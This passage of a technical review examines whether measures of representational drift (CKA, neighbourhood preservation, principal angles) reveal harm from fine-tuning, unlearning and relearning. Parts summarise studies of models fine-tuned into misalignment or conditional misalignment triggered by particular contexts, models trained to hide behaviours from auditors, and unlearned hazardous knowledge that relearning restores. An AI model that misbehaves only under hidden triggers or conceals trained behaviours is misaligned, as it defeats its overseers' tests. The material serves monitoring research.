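An overlap of 0.8 with the base model could result from training that taught the model something useful, training that damaged it, or a rearrangement that didn't affect its answers. Tonmoy argues that measures of drift detect change but can't distinguish these cases. To know whether a change did harm, a team also needs to know the training objective or have calibration data from earlier runs in which it measured both drift and behaviour.

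### Different activations, same output

Part of the argument is mathematical. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers and no nonlinear step between them. Such a network turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q, and change the first layer's weights to QW₁ and the second layer's to W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations become QW₁x, but the output is still

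W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The hidden layer can therefore drift far without changing the network's output. The output can also change while the hidden layer stays the same, if only W₂ is changed.

Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden activations without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the points resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. This took a purpose-built optimiser, and ordinary training may never change the activations this much. In the two-layer case, the networks that best tolerate random errors in their weights have much less freedom. The training data determine the dot products between their hidden activations, so those activations can only be rotated or reflected.

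Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, looked for the same asymmetry in 58 trained image classifiers. They connected layers from different networks through a small trained adapter and checked whether one layer could replace the other. Layers with very similar representations nearly always could, but layers with quite different representations often could too. The adapter matters because later layers in a fine-tuned model have no adapter to compensate when a signal moves to different neurons, as it did when the toy layer tilted.

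### Tonmoy's experiments on a search model

These results show that harmless drift is possible, but not that fine-tuning produces it. Tonmoy tested whether fine-tuning produces harmless drift in E5, a text encoder for search. E5 turns queries and passages into lists of numbers called embeddings, and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Its contrastive training moves a query's embedding closer to that of the matching passage and further from those of other passages.

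Tonmoy continued E5's contrastive training in some runs. Other runs used masked-word training, in which the model fills in words hidden from a text. Tonmoy also made a version by adding random noise to E5's weights, then measured search quality on MS MARCO (a set of web queries) and NFCorpus (a medical collection), scoring from 0 to 100 how well the model ordered its top ten results.

Besides CKA, Tonmoy used a neighbourhood preservation score (NPS). For each of 1,000 fixed inputs, one finds the ten nearest other inputs before and after the change, N₀(x) and N₁(x), and counts how many appear in both lists:

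NPS = average over x of |N₀(x) ∩ N₁(x)| / 10

A score of 1 means every input kept all ten neighbours, while shuffling the inputs at random would give about 0.01. Rotating all the embeddings together does not change the score.

| Change to E5 | NPS | CKA | MS MARCO (points) | NFCorpus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive training, LoRA | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
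| Random noise | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked-word training, Wikipedia | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked-word training, MS MARCO passages | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

Apart from the random low-rank change, CKA ranges only from 0.81 to 0.88, but the drop on MS MARCO ranges from 1.3 to 10.2 points. Tonmoy concludes that the objective determines the damage and that neither measure of drift reveals it.

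In one control, Tonmoy replaced the trained LoRA additions with random ones of the same rank and size in each layer. The random additions barely moved the embeddings and did no harm, so the size of a weight change doesn't determine how far activations drift. In another, contrastive training updated every weight and gave similar results to LoRA, so LoRA's low rank doesn't explain why contrastive training did so little damage.

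The training text was another possible explanation, since the first masked-word runs used Wikipedia. Tonmoy repeated them on the passages from the contrastive runs, and the MS MARCO score fell by 10.2 points. Tonmoy had decided in advance to attribute the drop to the training objective if it was at least 5 points.

### Was the drift really matched?

Tonmoy describes the E5 comparison as holding drift fixed, at an NPS of about 0.48. But the contrastive LoRA runs had an NPS of 0.60, so inputs lost 40% of their neighbours in those runs, compared with 57% in the most damaging runs. Tonmoy calls this gap conservative because the damage differed by much more than the drift did. But the gap favours the opposing view, under which runs with more drift should do more damage. Across the six rows of the table, the rank correlation between drift and damage is 0.94 on both benchmarks, with either NPS or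 CKA as the measure of drift.

Tonmoy defends the comparison with a ratio test. Among four of the conditions, the largest MS MARCO loss was 7.85 times the smallest, while the largest drift was 1.4 times the smallest. This shows only that damage isn't proportional to drift. A measure that ranks damage perfectly could produce the same pattern if damage grows faster than drift. In Raju's noise experiment, for example, raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.25 multiplied Procrustes drift by 2.6 and accuracy loss by 12.5.

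How well drift matches harm also depends on the inputs used to measure it. When Tonmoy measured drift on NFCorpus's medical passages instead of MS MARCO queries, both NPS and CKA ranked the six changes in the order of their effect on NFCorpus. By CKA, noise moved the embeddings less than full contrastive training did on the queries, but more on the passages (a similarity of 0.864 against 0.893), in line with the greater damage it did on NFCorpus. Six changes are too few to establish a rule, but Wu also found that drift on a task's own inputs was the better guide to forgetting.

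Random noise and full contrastive training have the closest NPS values in the table, at 0.570 and 0.569. Noise lowered the NFCorpus score about four times as much, and neither change clearly lowered the MS MARCO score. This pair supports Tonmoy, at least for drift measured on general queries. A better test of the main claim would use an early checkpoint from masked-word training, when NPS was still about 0.60. If its search quality were already well below the contrastive model's, the training objective would matter beyond its effect on the amount of drift.

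### Large drift with a large improvement

Tonmoy's experiment on BERT, an older text encoder, gives better support. BERT originally learned by predicting masked words, so more masked-word training changes it little. After 50 epochs of this training, its NPS was 0.836 and its NFCorpus score had risen by 1.17 points. Contrastive training on the same passages reduced NPS to 0.321 and raised the score by 15.95 points, from 7.0 to 22.9.

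Tonmoy had planned this as another matched comparison. The preregistration required an NPS between 0.28 and 0.36 for the masked-word run, but the actual value was so far outside this range that the test was invalid by Tonmoy's own rules.

Even without the match, the comparison is useful because contrastive training moved BERT further than any change moved E5, yet search improved considerably. Any NPS threshold that flagged the damaging E5 runs would also have flagged this improvement. Drift alone therefore doesn't show whether performance rose or fell.

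BERT was poor at search before these runs, though, so it had little search ability to lose. Tonmoy reports only search scores, and contrastive training may have damaged BERT's ability to predict masked words. Whether a run did harm depends on which ability one tests. Masked-word training also produced a sizeable gain with only small drift, raising BERT's MS MARCO score by 6.7 points.

Measurements of ability can also mislead. Tonmoy trained two classifiers on the same E5 embeddings to sort bank customers' questions by topic. One, trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed regularization strength, scored 63.5%. The other, trained on all 10,000 examples with the regularization strength chosen by cross-validation, scored 92.1%. During contrastive fine-tuning, the weaker classifier's score rose to about 78%, while the stronger one's stayed near 93%. Anyone using only the weaker classifier would have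 concluded that drift had improved the embeddings for this task.

### Drift from a meaningless prompt

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they changed a model's prompt instead of its weights. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B various optimised prompts for labelling online comments, along with a placebo prompt of matching length, made of padding with no information about the task. The placebo moved the activations substantially and made the labels worse. It also reproduced patterns that might have seemed typical of useful adaptation, such as a large shift common to all inputs in the early layers.

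To find which part of the movement mattered, Aleksandrov and colleagues first added the average shift to the model under its original prompt. This worked no better than adding a random direction of the same length. They then transferred each comment's own shift between differently prompted versions of the model. In a late layer, this closed 83% to 92% of the gap between the versions' output probabilities. The effect of a prompt therefore depended mainly on how individual inputs moved, which is information that both an average and a subspace distance discard.

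### Measures Tonmoy did not try

Tonmoy attributes the failure to geometric similarity in general, but the experiments used only NPS, CKA and a measure of how evenly the embeddings spread across directions. They didn't use principal angles, so they don't show whether contrastive and masked-word training tilt the activation subspace by different amounts.

Principal angles might not help much with E5's final embeddings. If the same checkpoint embeds both queries and passages, rotating all the embeddings together leaves every search result unchanged. The angles could matter more in earlier layers, where the next layer depends on information being in particular directions, or when a new checkpoint embeds the queries but an old one embedded the passages.

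Fine-tuning runs can match on one measure and differ on another. Xia compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of CLIP on satellite images and found that both spread the model's attention over more of the image by almost the same amount (0.98% and 0.99%). Yet the LoRA model kept 86.4% of its original accuracy on everyday pictures, while the fully fine-tuned model kept 41.2%. Their CKA scores also differed, at 0.900 and 0.802 respectively.

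### An earlier benchmark of similarity measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared CKA, Procrustes and versions of CCA by how well they track what a network can do. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect performance and not to changes that don't.

In one test, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's activations, starting with those of least variance, and checked how well a simple classifier could still label film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance from the original activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give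 50%). Procrustes reached it after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

CKA misses the deletions because it gives little weight to low-variance directions. In the earlier example of a layer with one direction of variance 100 and ten of variance 1, deleting all ten small directions lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.9995. Procrustes distance, computed after scaling both representations to equal size, rises from 0 to 0.31, out of a maximum of 1.41.

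Low-rank subspace overlap would do even worse than CKA on this test. At k = 10, the overlap stays at exactly 1 as long as at least ten of BERT's 768 directions remain, because the deletions leave the ten largest untouched.

PWCCA, a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the activations they account for, detected the deletions earliest, at about 55%. But it was too sensitive to random seeds. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a differently seeded model than from any other layer of its own network.

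For the full benchmark, Ding and colleagues took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference. They measured every other representation's distance from it and correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | What accuracy was measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
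| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes always scored close to the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that consistency. Its average over these tasks was only slightly higher than the others' (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). Scores varied far more between tasks than between measures. All three measures did well when the representations came from different layers or had lost many directions, but did badly on the tasks in the last two rows.

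The fine-tuning row is the closest to a comparison of checkpoints, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. They performed similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the difficult pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed on ordinary pairs had a correlation of about 0.5 with these differences in accuracy. This is some evidence for the early-warning view, but the correlation is too low to judge a single model.

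### What later benchmarks found

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and six tests. Some tests checked whether a measure could recognise models trained on randomised labels or on data with misleading shortcuts. No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

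Two of the tests directly address whether drift shows change or harm. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, then correlated each measure with how much the models' output probabilities differed and with how much their accuracy differed. The results for BERT on film reviews were as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with difference in outputs | Correlation with difference in accuracy |
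|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Eigenspace overlap | −0.21 | −0.38 |

The first three measures gave some indication of whether two models would answer differently, but almost none of whether one would be more accurate. This is what we would expect if Tonmoy is right, and the Jaccard measure is closely related to NPS. But the test is hard, because models that differ only in their seeds may have nearly the same accuracy, which leaves little difference for any measure to detect.

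Eigenspace overlap is the closest of the 24 measures to the overlap between activation subspaces, but its poor result is weak evidence about checkpoints. It compares patterns across inputs instead of directions among neurons, and it keeps every direction. With 872 sentences in the film-review test set and 768 neurons in BERT, even two unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.88.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on these results by combining several layers into one comparison. Their version of CKA reached correlations of 0.41 and 0.20 on Ding and colleagues' antonym and numerical tests, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA. On the BERT accuracy test it reached 0.43. Even these scores leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Layers spread through the network worked best for predicting accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for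 predicting outputs.

### Alarms and calibration

Tonmoy accepts that drift can track damage within one kind of training, as it did in Xia's CLIP runs, which all trained the model to classify images. The dispute is mostly about comparing drift between runs with different objectives, or setting one drift threshold for all of them.

Monitoring overall drift can still be useful if alarms are rare, because an alarm only has to prompt a closer look. In the BERT example, the alarm would have led to one unnecessary behavioural test, which would have shown an improvement. But if most useful fine-tuning sets off the alarm, a team ends up testing nearly every checkpoint and gains little from measuring drift.

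Missed damage is a more serious problem for an alarm, but Tonmoy's experiments contain no clear case of it, since every run that did serious damage also drifted considerably. On E5, an NPS threshold of 0.5 would have caught all the masked-word runs without flagging the contrastive ones, though it would have missed the damage that noise did on NFCorpus. Ding and colleagues' deletions are stronger evidence that damage can go undetected, since accuracy fell by 17 points before CKA showed an unusual change. But that damage was artificial, and fine-tuning may rarely remove small directions so selectively.

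Supporters of behaviour-linked monitoring can largely accept Tonmoy's argument, because their method adds calibration to drift measures. Nghiem and colleagues use graded answers from earlier runs to distinguish harmful movements through trait space from harmless ones. Tonmoy likewise recommends pairing drift measures with calibration data from the task the model will perform.

Tonmoy instead proposes recording the pretraining and fine-tuning objectives and expecting damage where they conflict. This could have helped predict the harm to E5 from masked-word training, but Tonmoy infers the conflict from the type of objective and doesn't measure whether the gradients oppose each other. It also wouldn't have helped with Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports runs, in which the reckless and cautious models had the same training objective.

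## What internal drift shows that behavioural tests miss

If drift doesn't show harm by itself, the value of measuring it depends on what it reveals that a model's outputs don't. A model's internals may change while its behaviour stays the same. Fine-tuning may change a model in ways that nobody thinks to test. A model may stop showing a behaviour but keep the representation behind it. Researchers have found examples of all three, but the hidden change mattered much more in some than in others.

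### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B is the most detailed example of internal change under stable behaviour. Wilam looked for the neurons that respond to each construct, a piece of Python grammar such as the keyword "for". One set of prompts uses the construct in its grammatical role, and another uses the same word elsewhere, for example in a comment. A neuron's average activation on the first set minus its average on the second measures how strongly it responds to the role. The 5% of neurons with the largest differences, 7,373 in total, are the construct's carriers.

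Two sets of prompts give slightly different carriers even if the model hasn't changed. Wilam therefore generated the full set of prompts twice, with the same code templates in different surroundings, and ran both versions at every checkpoint. Within a trained checkpoint, the two versions agree on about 84% of the carriers. The remaining 16% is treated as noise, and only turnover beyond it counts as change. Late in pretraining, carriers measured 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart still differed by 30 percentage points more than the noise.

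For the 16 constructs whose loss had settled early in training, Wilam also tested how much the model relied on the carriers. The test compared the rise in loss after removing the carriers with the rise after removing a random set of the same size.

| Training so far | Extra loss from removing the current carriers (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
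| 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and an extra 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third. The intervals are wide because the test covers only 16 constructs, but the model seems to have relied more on its current carriers as training went on. A linear classifier could still read the constructs from the activations with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at the three checkpoints tested.

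This drift did no visible harm to people using the model, but it would matter to someone who edits or monitors particular neurons. By the end of training, only 14% of the carriers from the 84-billion-token checkpoint were still carriers. Removing those old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, and the interval for that difference includes zero. An intervention aimed at the old neurons would therefore have largely missed its target, and no one would have seen this from the stable loss.

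Of the neurons that dropped out of a construct's set between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set. The set as a whole never reassembled. Wilam thinks the most likely explanation is that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and training moves the model among them.

These results are neuron counts and don't measure principal angles. Wilam does compare whole response profiles using a cosine, but each profile is a single direction across all layers, so the cosine can't be converted into the overlap between two activation subspaces. The stable behaviour is also limited to certain points in Python code. The model's overall training loss was still falling, so learning elsewhere may have caused some of the turnover.

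The study also covers only pretraining. Its closest checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, about eight times the length of the short fine-tuning runs that Nghiem and colleagues monitored. Fine-tuning might replace far fewer carriers.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Ordinary tests can also miss a change because they cover the wrong topics. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others had learned to give bad advice, to keep a word secret in a guessing game or, in one case, to express a love of cats.

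The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and averaged it over the samples. To interpret this average, they inserted it into the model and recorded which tokens became likely. They also added it to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the likely tokens included "Culinary", and with the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cakes.

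A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. When it had the activation results and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the activation results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It also gave a detailed and largely correct description in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

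The trace affected the models' predictions. In three small models, Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the models had been using that direction. In the Qwen and Llama models, loss on ordinary text fell, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting that slightly worsened their predictions on other text. The result for Gemma was unclear.

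The trace is a shift in the average activation, so an overlap or CKA score would not detect it. Measuring how far the average moved would detect the trace but would not show that it had to do with cakes. These results are therefore evidence for reading the direction of a change rather than measuring its size.

Minder and colleagues also warn that their test models are unusually easy to interpret. When they mixed equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning documents, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. In one Llama model, adding a tenth as much web text removed the trace, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

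The information may not be hidden from the outputs either. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores (logits) that the original and fine-tuned models gave to every possible next token on unrelated web text:

Δ(token) = fine-tuned score − original score

Listing the tokens that fine-tuning boosted most often revealed the fine-tuning topic better than activation differences did, at every mixture from no web text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data. In models with deliberately implanted biases, the same method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without using any prior information about them.

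This is a behavioural test in the broad sense because it uses only outputs, but those outputs include the scores for the whole vocabulary, not just the text the model writes. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score in a sentence about tax law without writing it there. The agent that could only chat with the models missed most of the fine-tuning aims partly because it had no access to these scores.

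*AuditBench* (2026) made a broader comparison of tools for finding hidden behaviours in models trained not to confess them. Here too, the best tools that didn't read activations did better overall than those that did, although tools that read activations raised an auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models.

### Forgetting that isn't erasure

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually test whether the model still answers correctly on the material it was meant to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) added a short round of fine-tuning to see whether the knowledge came back.

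In one experiment, the language model Yi-6B started with 78.9% accuracy on scientific abstracts and computer code. It then received 100 successive requests to forget this material through gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less probable. Afterwards, the model relearned from the forgotten material.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
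|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Mean PCA distance measures how far the average activation has moved within the plane of the original model's two main directions, averaged over layers. All three runs had lost most of their accuracy, but only the one with the large distance failed to recover. Xu and colleagues conclude that the distance, measured before relearning, predicts whether forgetting is reversible.

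Results from three learning rates are weak evidence that the distance is needed for this prediction, because the run that didn't recover also had the lowest accuracy after unlearning and a learning rate 6 to 10 times as high as the others. An unlearning method that trains on random labels gives better evidence that accuracy isn't enough. It left accuracy at 0.1% with the middle learning rate and 0.0% with the highest, but relearning restored the first model to 80.8% and the second to only 4.3%. The learning rate would still have distinguished the two models.

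A distance threshold doesn't transfer between relearning procedures. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a method that updates only selected weights and measured a distance of 11.8, almost the same as in the middle row of the table. But this time they retrained the model on material it was meant to keep, and accuracy recovered only from 37.8% to 46.9%. They therefore limit their claim to a fixed relearning budget and data source.

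Xu and colleagues also calculated CKA and the cosine between each layer's leading activation direction before and after unlearning. The square of this cosine is the overlap at k = 1. After a single request to forget, both measures stayed close to 1 and relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. This fits with the knowledge having survived unlearning, but relearning from the forgotten material could also have taught it again. In two of the runs above, accuracy ended higher than before unlearning.

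In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out the possibility that relearning simply taught the model the tested facts again. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to unlearn material about hazardous cybersecurity, then retrained it on 80% of that material. They tested it on the other 20%, which shared as little information as possible with the rest. One standard unlearning method reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, near the 25% expected from guessing, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. The retraining data did not include the tested facts, so most of that knowledge had probably survived unlearning.

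To see what relearning undid, Xiao and colleagues measured recovery along each principal direction vₖ of the original activations:

recoveryₖ = (h_unlearned − h_relearned) · vₖ / (h_unlearned − h_original) · vₖ

A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change along that direction. Unlearning had moved the activations mainly along high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of this movement. It reversed less of the smaller changes along low-variance directions.

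Their simplified model of training gives a reason:

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for one direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change along it. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%.

After unlearning, a large change in the high-variance directions may be the part that is easiest to undo. This is a problem for low-rank subspace measures, which keep only those directions. The possibility doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' result, because they compared whole runs and found that an extreme change went with permanent collapse.

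Xiao and colleagues also tried aiming unlearning at the low-variance directions. On its own this barely helped, lowering accuracy after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more when they also removed the main directions from the training gradients. With a different unlearning method, accuracy after relearning was 55.8% with neither change, 37.2% with the gradient technique and 31.6% with both.

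### Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

A model that has truly forgotten something should resemble one that never learned it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested this by training ten image classifiers from scratch without one of the usual ten categories. Pairs of these retrained models generally had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84 on images from the missing category. The team compared the retrained models with models that had learned the category and then unlearned it by various methods.

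They also fine-tuned models on five images from the missing category and counted the epochs needed to reach 90% accuracy on it.

| Model | Accuracy on the category after unlearning | Mean CKA with the retrained models | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
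| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | Never (0 of 3 runs) |

Accuracy on the category was near zero for every model, but CKA clearly separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. POUR-D and SSD also relearned the category sooner than the retrained models, which suggests that they had kept something useful. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but doing so destroyed its accuracy on all the other categories.

However, CKA did not predict how easily a model would relearn. POUR-D was closer to the retrained models than SSD was, yet it recovered sooner. Amnesiac was furthest from them and never recovered. A low CKA therefore shows that a model differs from one that never saw the data, but not that the data are recoverable.

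The comparison also requires several retrained models. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that, for one type of network, retrained models differed so much from each other that an unlearned model could be as close to the one chosen as the reference as another retrained model was. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that unlearned models were not always closer to the retrained model than the original model was, and concluded that successful unlearning need not reproduce the retrained model's internals.

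Behaviour can also change almost completely when CKA barely changes. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) used text alone to train LLaVA, an image-and-text model, to unlearn harmful responses. The success rate of harmful requests made through images then fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA on the image inputs stayed at 0.95. CKA can't show whether the model kept the harmful knowledge and learned to refuse, or whether a small change was enough to remove it.

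For unlearning, an internal measure can give a reason to doubt a good behavioural result, but the more convincing evidence in these studies came from trying to restore the knowledge and testing the outputs again.

### Choosing a checkpoint from its outputs

Behavioural tests can be enough when a team knows what to look for and tests often. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved checkpoints every few steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model had learned the task and graded its completions of 240 open-ended sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". They then looked for the last checkpoint whose completions were not significantly worse than those of a model trained on secure code.

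Seven runs became misaligned. In five of them, stopping at the chosen checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task skill, and the average over all seven was 93%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had acquired 93.3% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. The team chose the checkpoints without looking at activations.

Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. One DeepSeek base model finished 1.34 points below its control on the 10-point scale, but the gap was not statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run of another model as misaligned with a gap of only 1.00 because that gap was significant. Some checkpoints that passed may therefore have been somewhat worse than their controls.

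Stopping early also worked poorly when the training task was close to the misbehaviour. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of the training progress. Of the 15 insecure-code runs that became misaligned or less truthful, only five became both, so testing for only one would have missed some damage.

The chosen checkpoints could also hide misalignment. Under system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% after full training and 21% to 27% for the model trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have hidden much of the misalignment in this model, but probably prevented much of it in DeepSeek-V3.1. Telling these two cases apart required another behavioural test with different prompts.

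When good tests exist, a drift measure mainly saves work. Schreiber and Goldstein graded 720 completions for every checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor needs no written answers, and in 20 of 24 runs its alarm had gone off by the time misbehaviour crossed the danger threshold. The monitor could narrow down which checkpoints to grade, but the decision to stop a run would still depend on the graded answers.

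### When the tests lack the right prompt

Measuring drift would be more useful if it could reveal behaviour that standard tests never trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary-looking training can produce such behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one with 90%.

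Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on harmless examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Models first trained on insecure code could still misbehave in coding contexts after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

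These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show whether internal drift would have revealed the problem. A probe set without coding or fishing prompts might miss it for the same reason the standard questions did. Mixing in harmless data also weakens the activation traces that Minder and colleagues found, so it could hide the problem from both behavioural and internal tests. Kocher and colleagues' comparison of output scores was less affected by mixing, but they tested whether it could identify topics and biases, not whether it could find conditional misbehaviour.

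A team that knows its training data could add similar prompts to the probe set. Measuring drift on these prompts would not require guessing what form misbehaviour might take, as a behavioural test on the same prompts would. Some drift would be normal, so the team would also need a comparison model trained on a clean version of the same data, as in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment with reckless and cautious sports advice. The team would then look for misbehaviour first in contexts where the two models drifted differently.

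## How much measured drift is noise or an effect of the chosen rank

Two models can appear to drift differently just because of the prompts in the probe set. Those prompts are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different activation subspace for the same checkpoint. The rank, or number of directions the analyst keeps, also matters, because a poor choice can turn a tiny change into a large angle. A drift figure is therefore hard to interpret without a noise floor, the distance one would measure if only the sampled prompts had changed.

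### Why two estimates of one subspace differ

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over all prompts of a given kind, and let Σ̂ be its estimate from the probe set. The true activation subspace is spanned by the k directions of Σ with the largest variances, λ₁ to λₖ. Because Σ̂ differs slightly from Σ, its leading directions also differ slightly from those of Σ.

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far off they can be. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that translates directly into overlap:

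√(1 − overlap) ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖₂ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The left side is the normalised projection distance between the estimated and true subspaces. On the right, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖₂ is the largest singular value of the estimation error, and the denominator is the gap between the variances of the last direction kept and the first direction dropped. The distance is therefore at most twice the error divided by the gap.

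Suppose a layer has three sizeable directions, the probe set has 200 prompts, and the chosen rank is k = 2. Over all prompts, activations along the second and third directions are uncorrelated, with variances λ₂ and λ₃. In a sample of n prompts, they will have a covariance e of about √(λ₂λ₃/n) by chance, if the activations are roughly normally distributed. This covariance rotates the estimated second direction towards the third by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₂ − λ₃).

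| | Clear gap | Flat spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of the three directions | 20, 10, 1 | 20, 1.1, 1 |
| Gap after the second direction | 9 | 0.1 |
| Typical chance covariance | 0.22 | 0.074 |
| Davis–Kahan limit on the distance | 0.05 | None (1.48, above the maximum of 1) |
| Angle between estimated and true subspace | 1.4° | 28° |
| Overlap | 0.9997 | 0.89 |

The error is smaller in the flat case, yet the angle is 20 times as large. The angle could easily be larger still, because with 200 prompts the estimated variances are typically off by about 10%. That is as much as the gap, so the second and third directions may swap places.

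Running the same prompts through both checkpoints removes this sampling error if the model has not changed. But a flat spectrum is still a problem once training changes the model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the variance of the third direction from 1 to 1.2, which puts it above the second. The rank-2 subspace then contains the third direction instead of the second. The largest principal angle is 90 degrees and the overlap falls to 0.5, although no direction has turned. At rank 1 or rank 3, the overlap is still 1.

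The best place to set the rank is therefore where the variances drop sharply. If they never do, the report should give the overlap at several ranks. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) did a similar check on subspaces for different behaviours and found that the size of the overlaps varied with the rank, but the order of the relationships between categories stayed stable.

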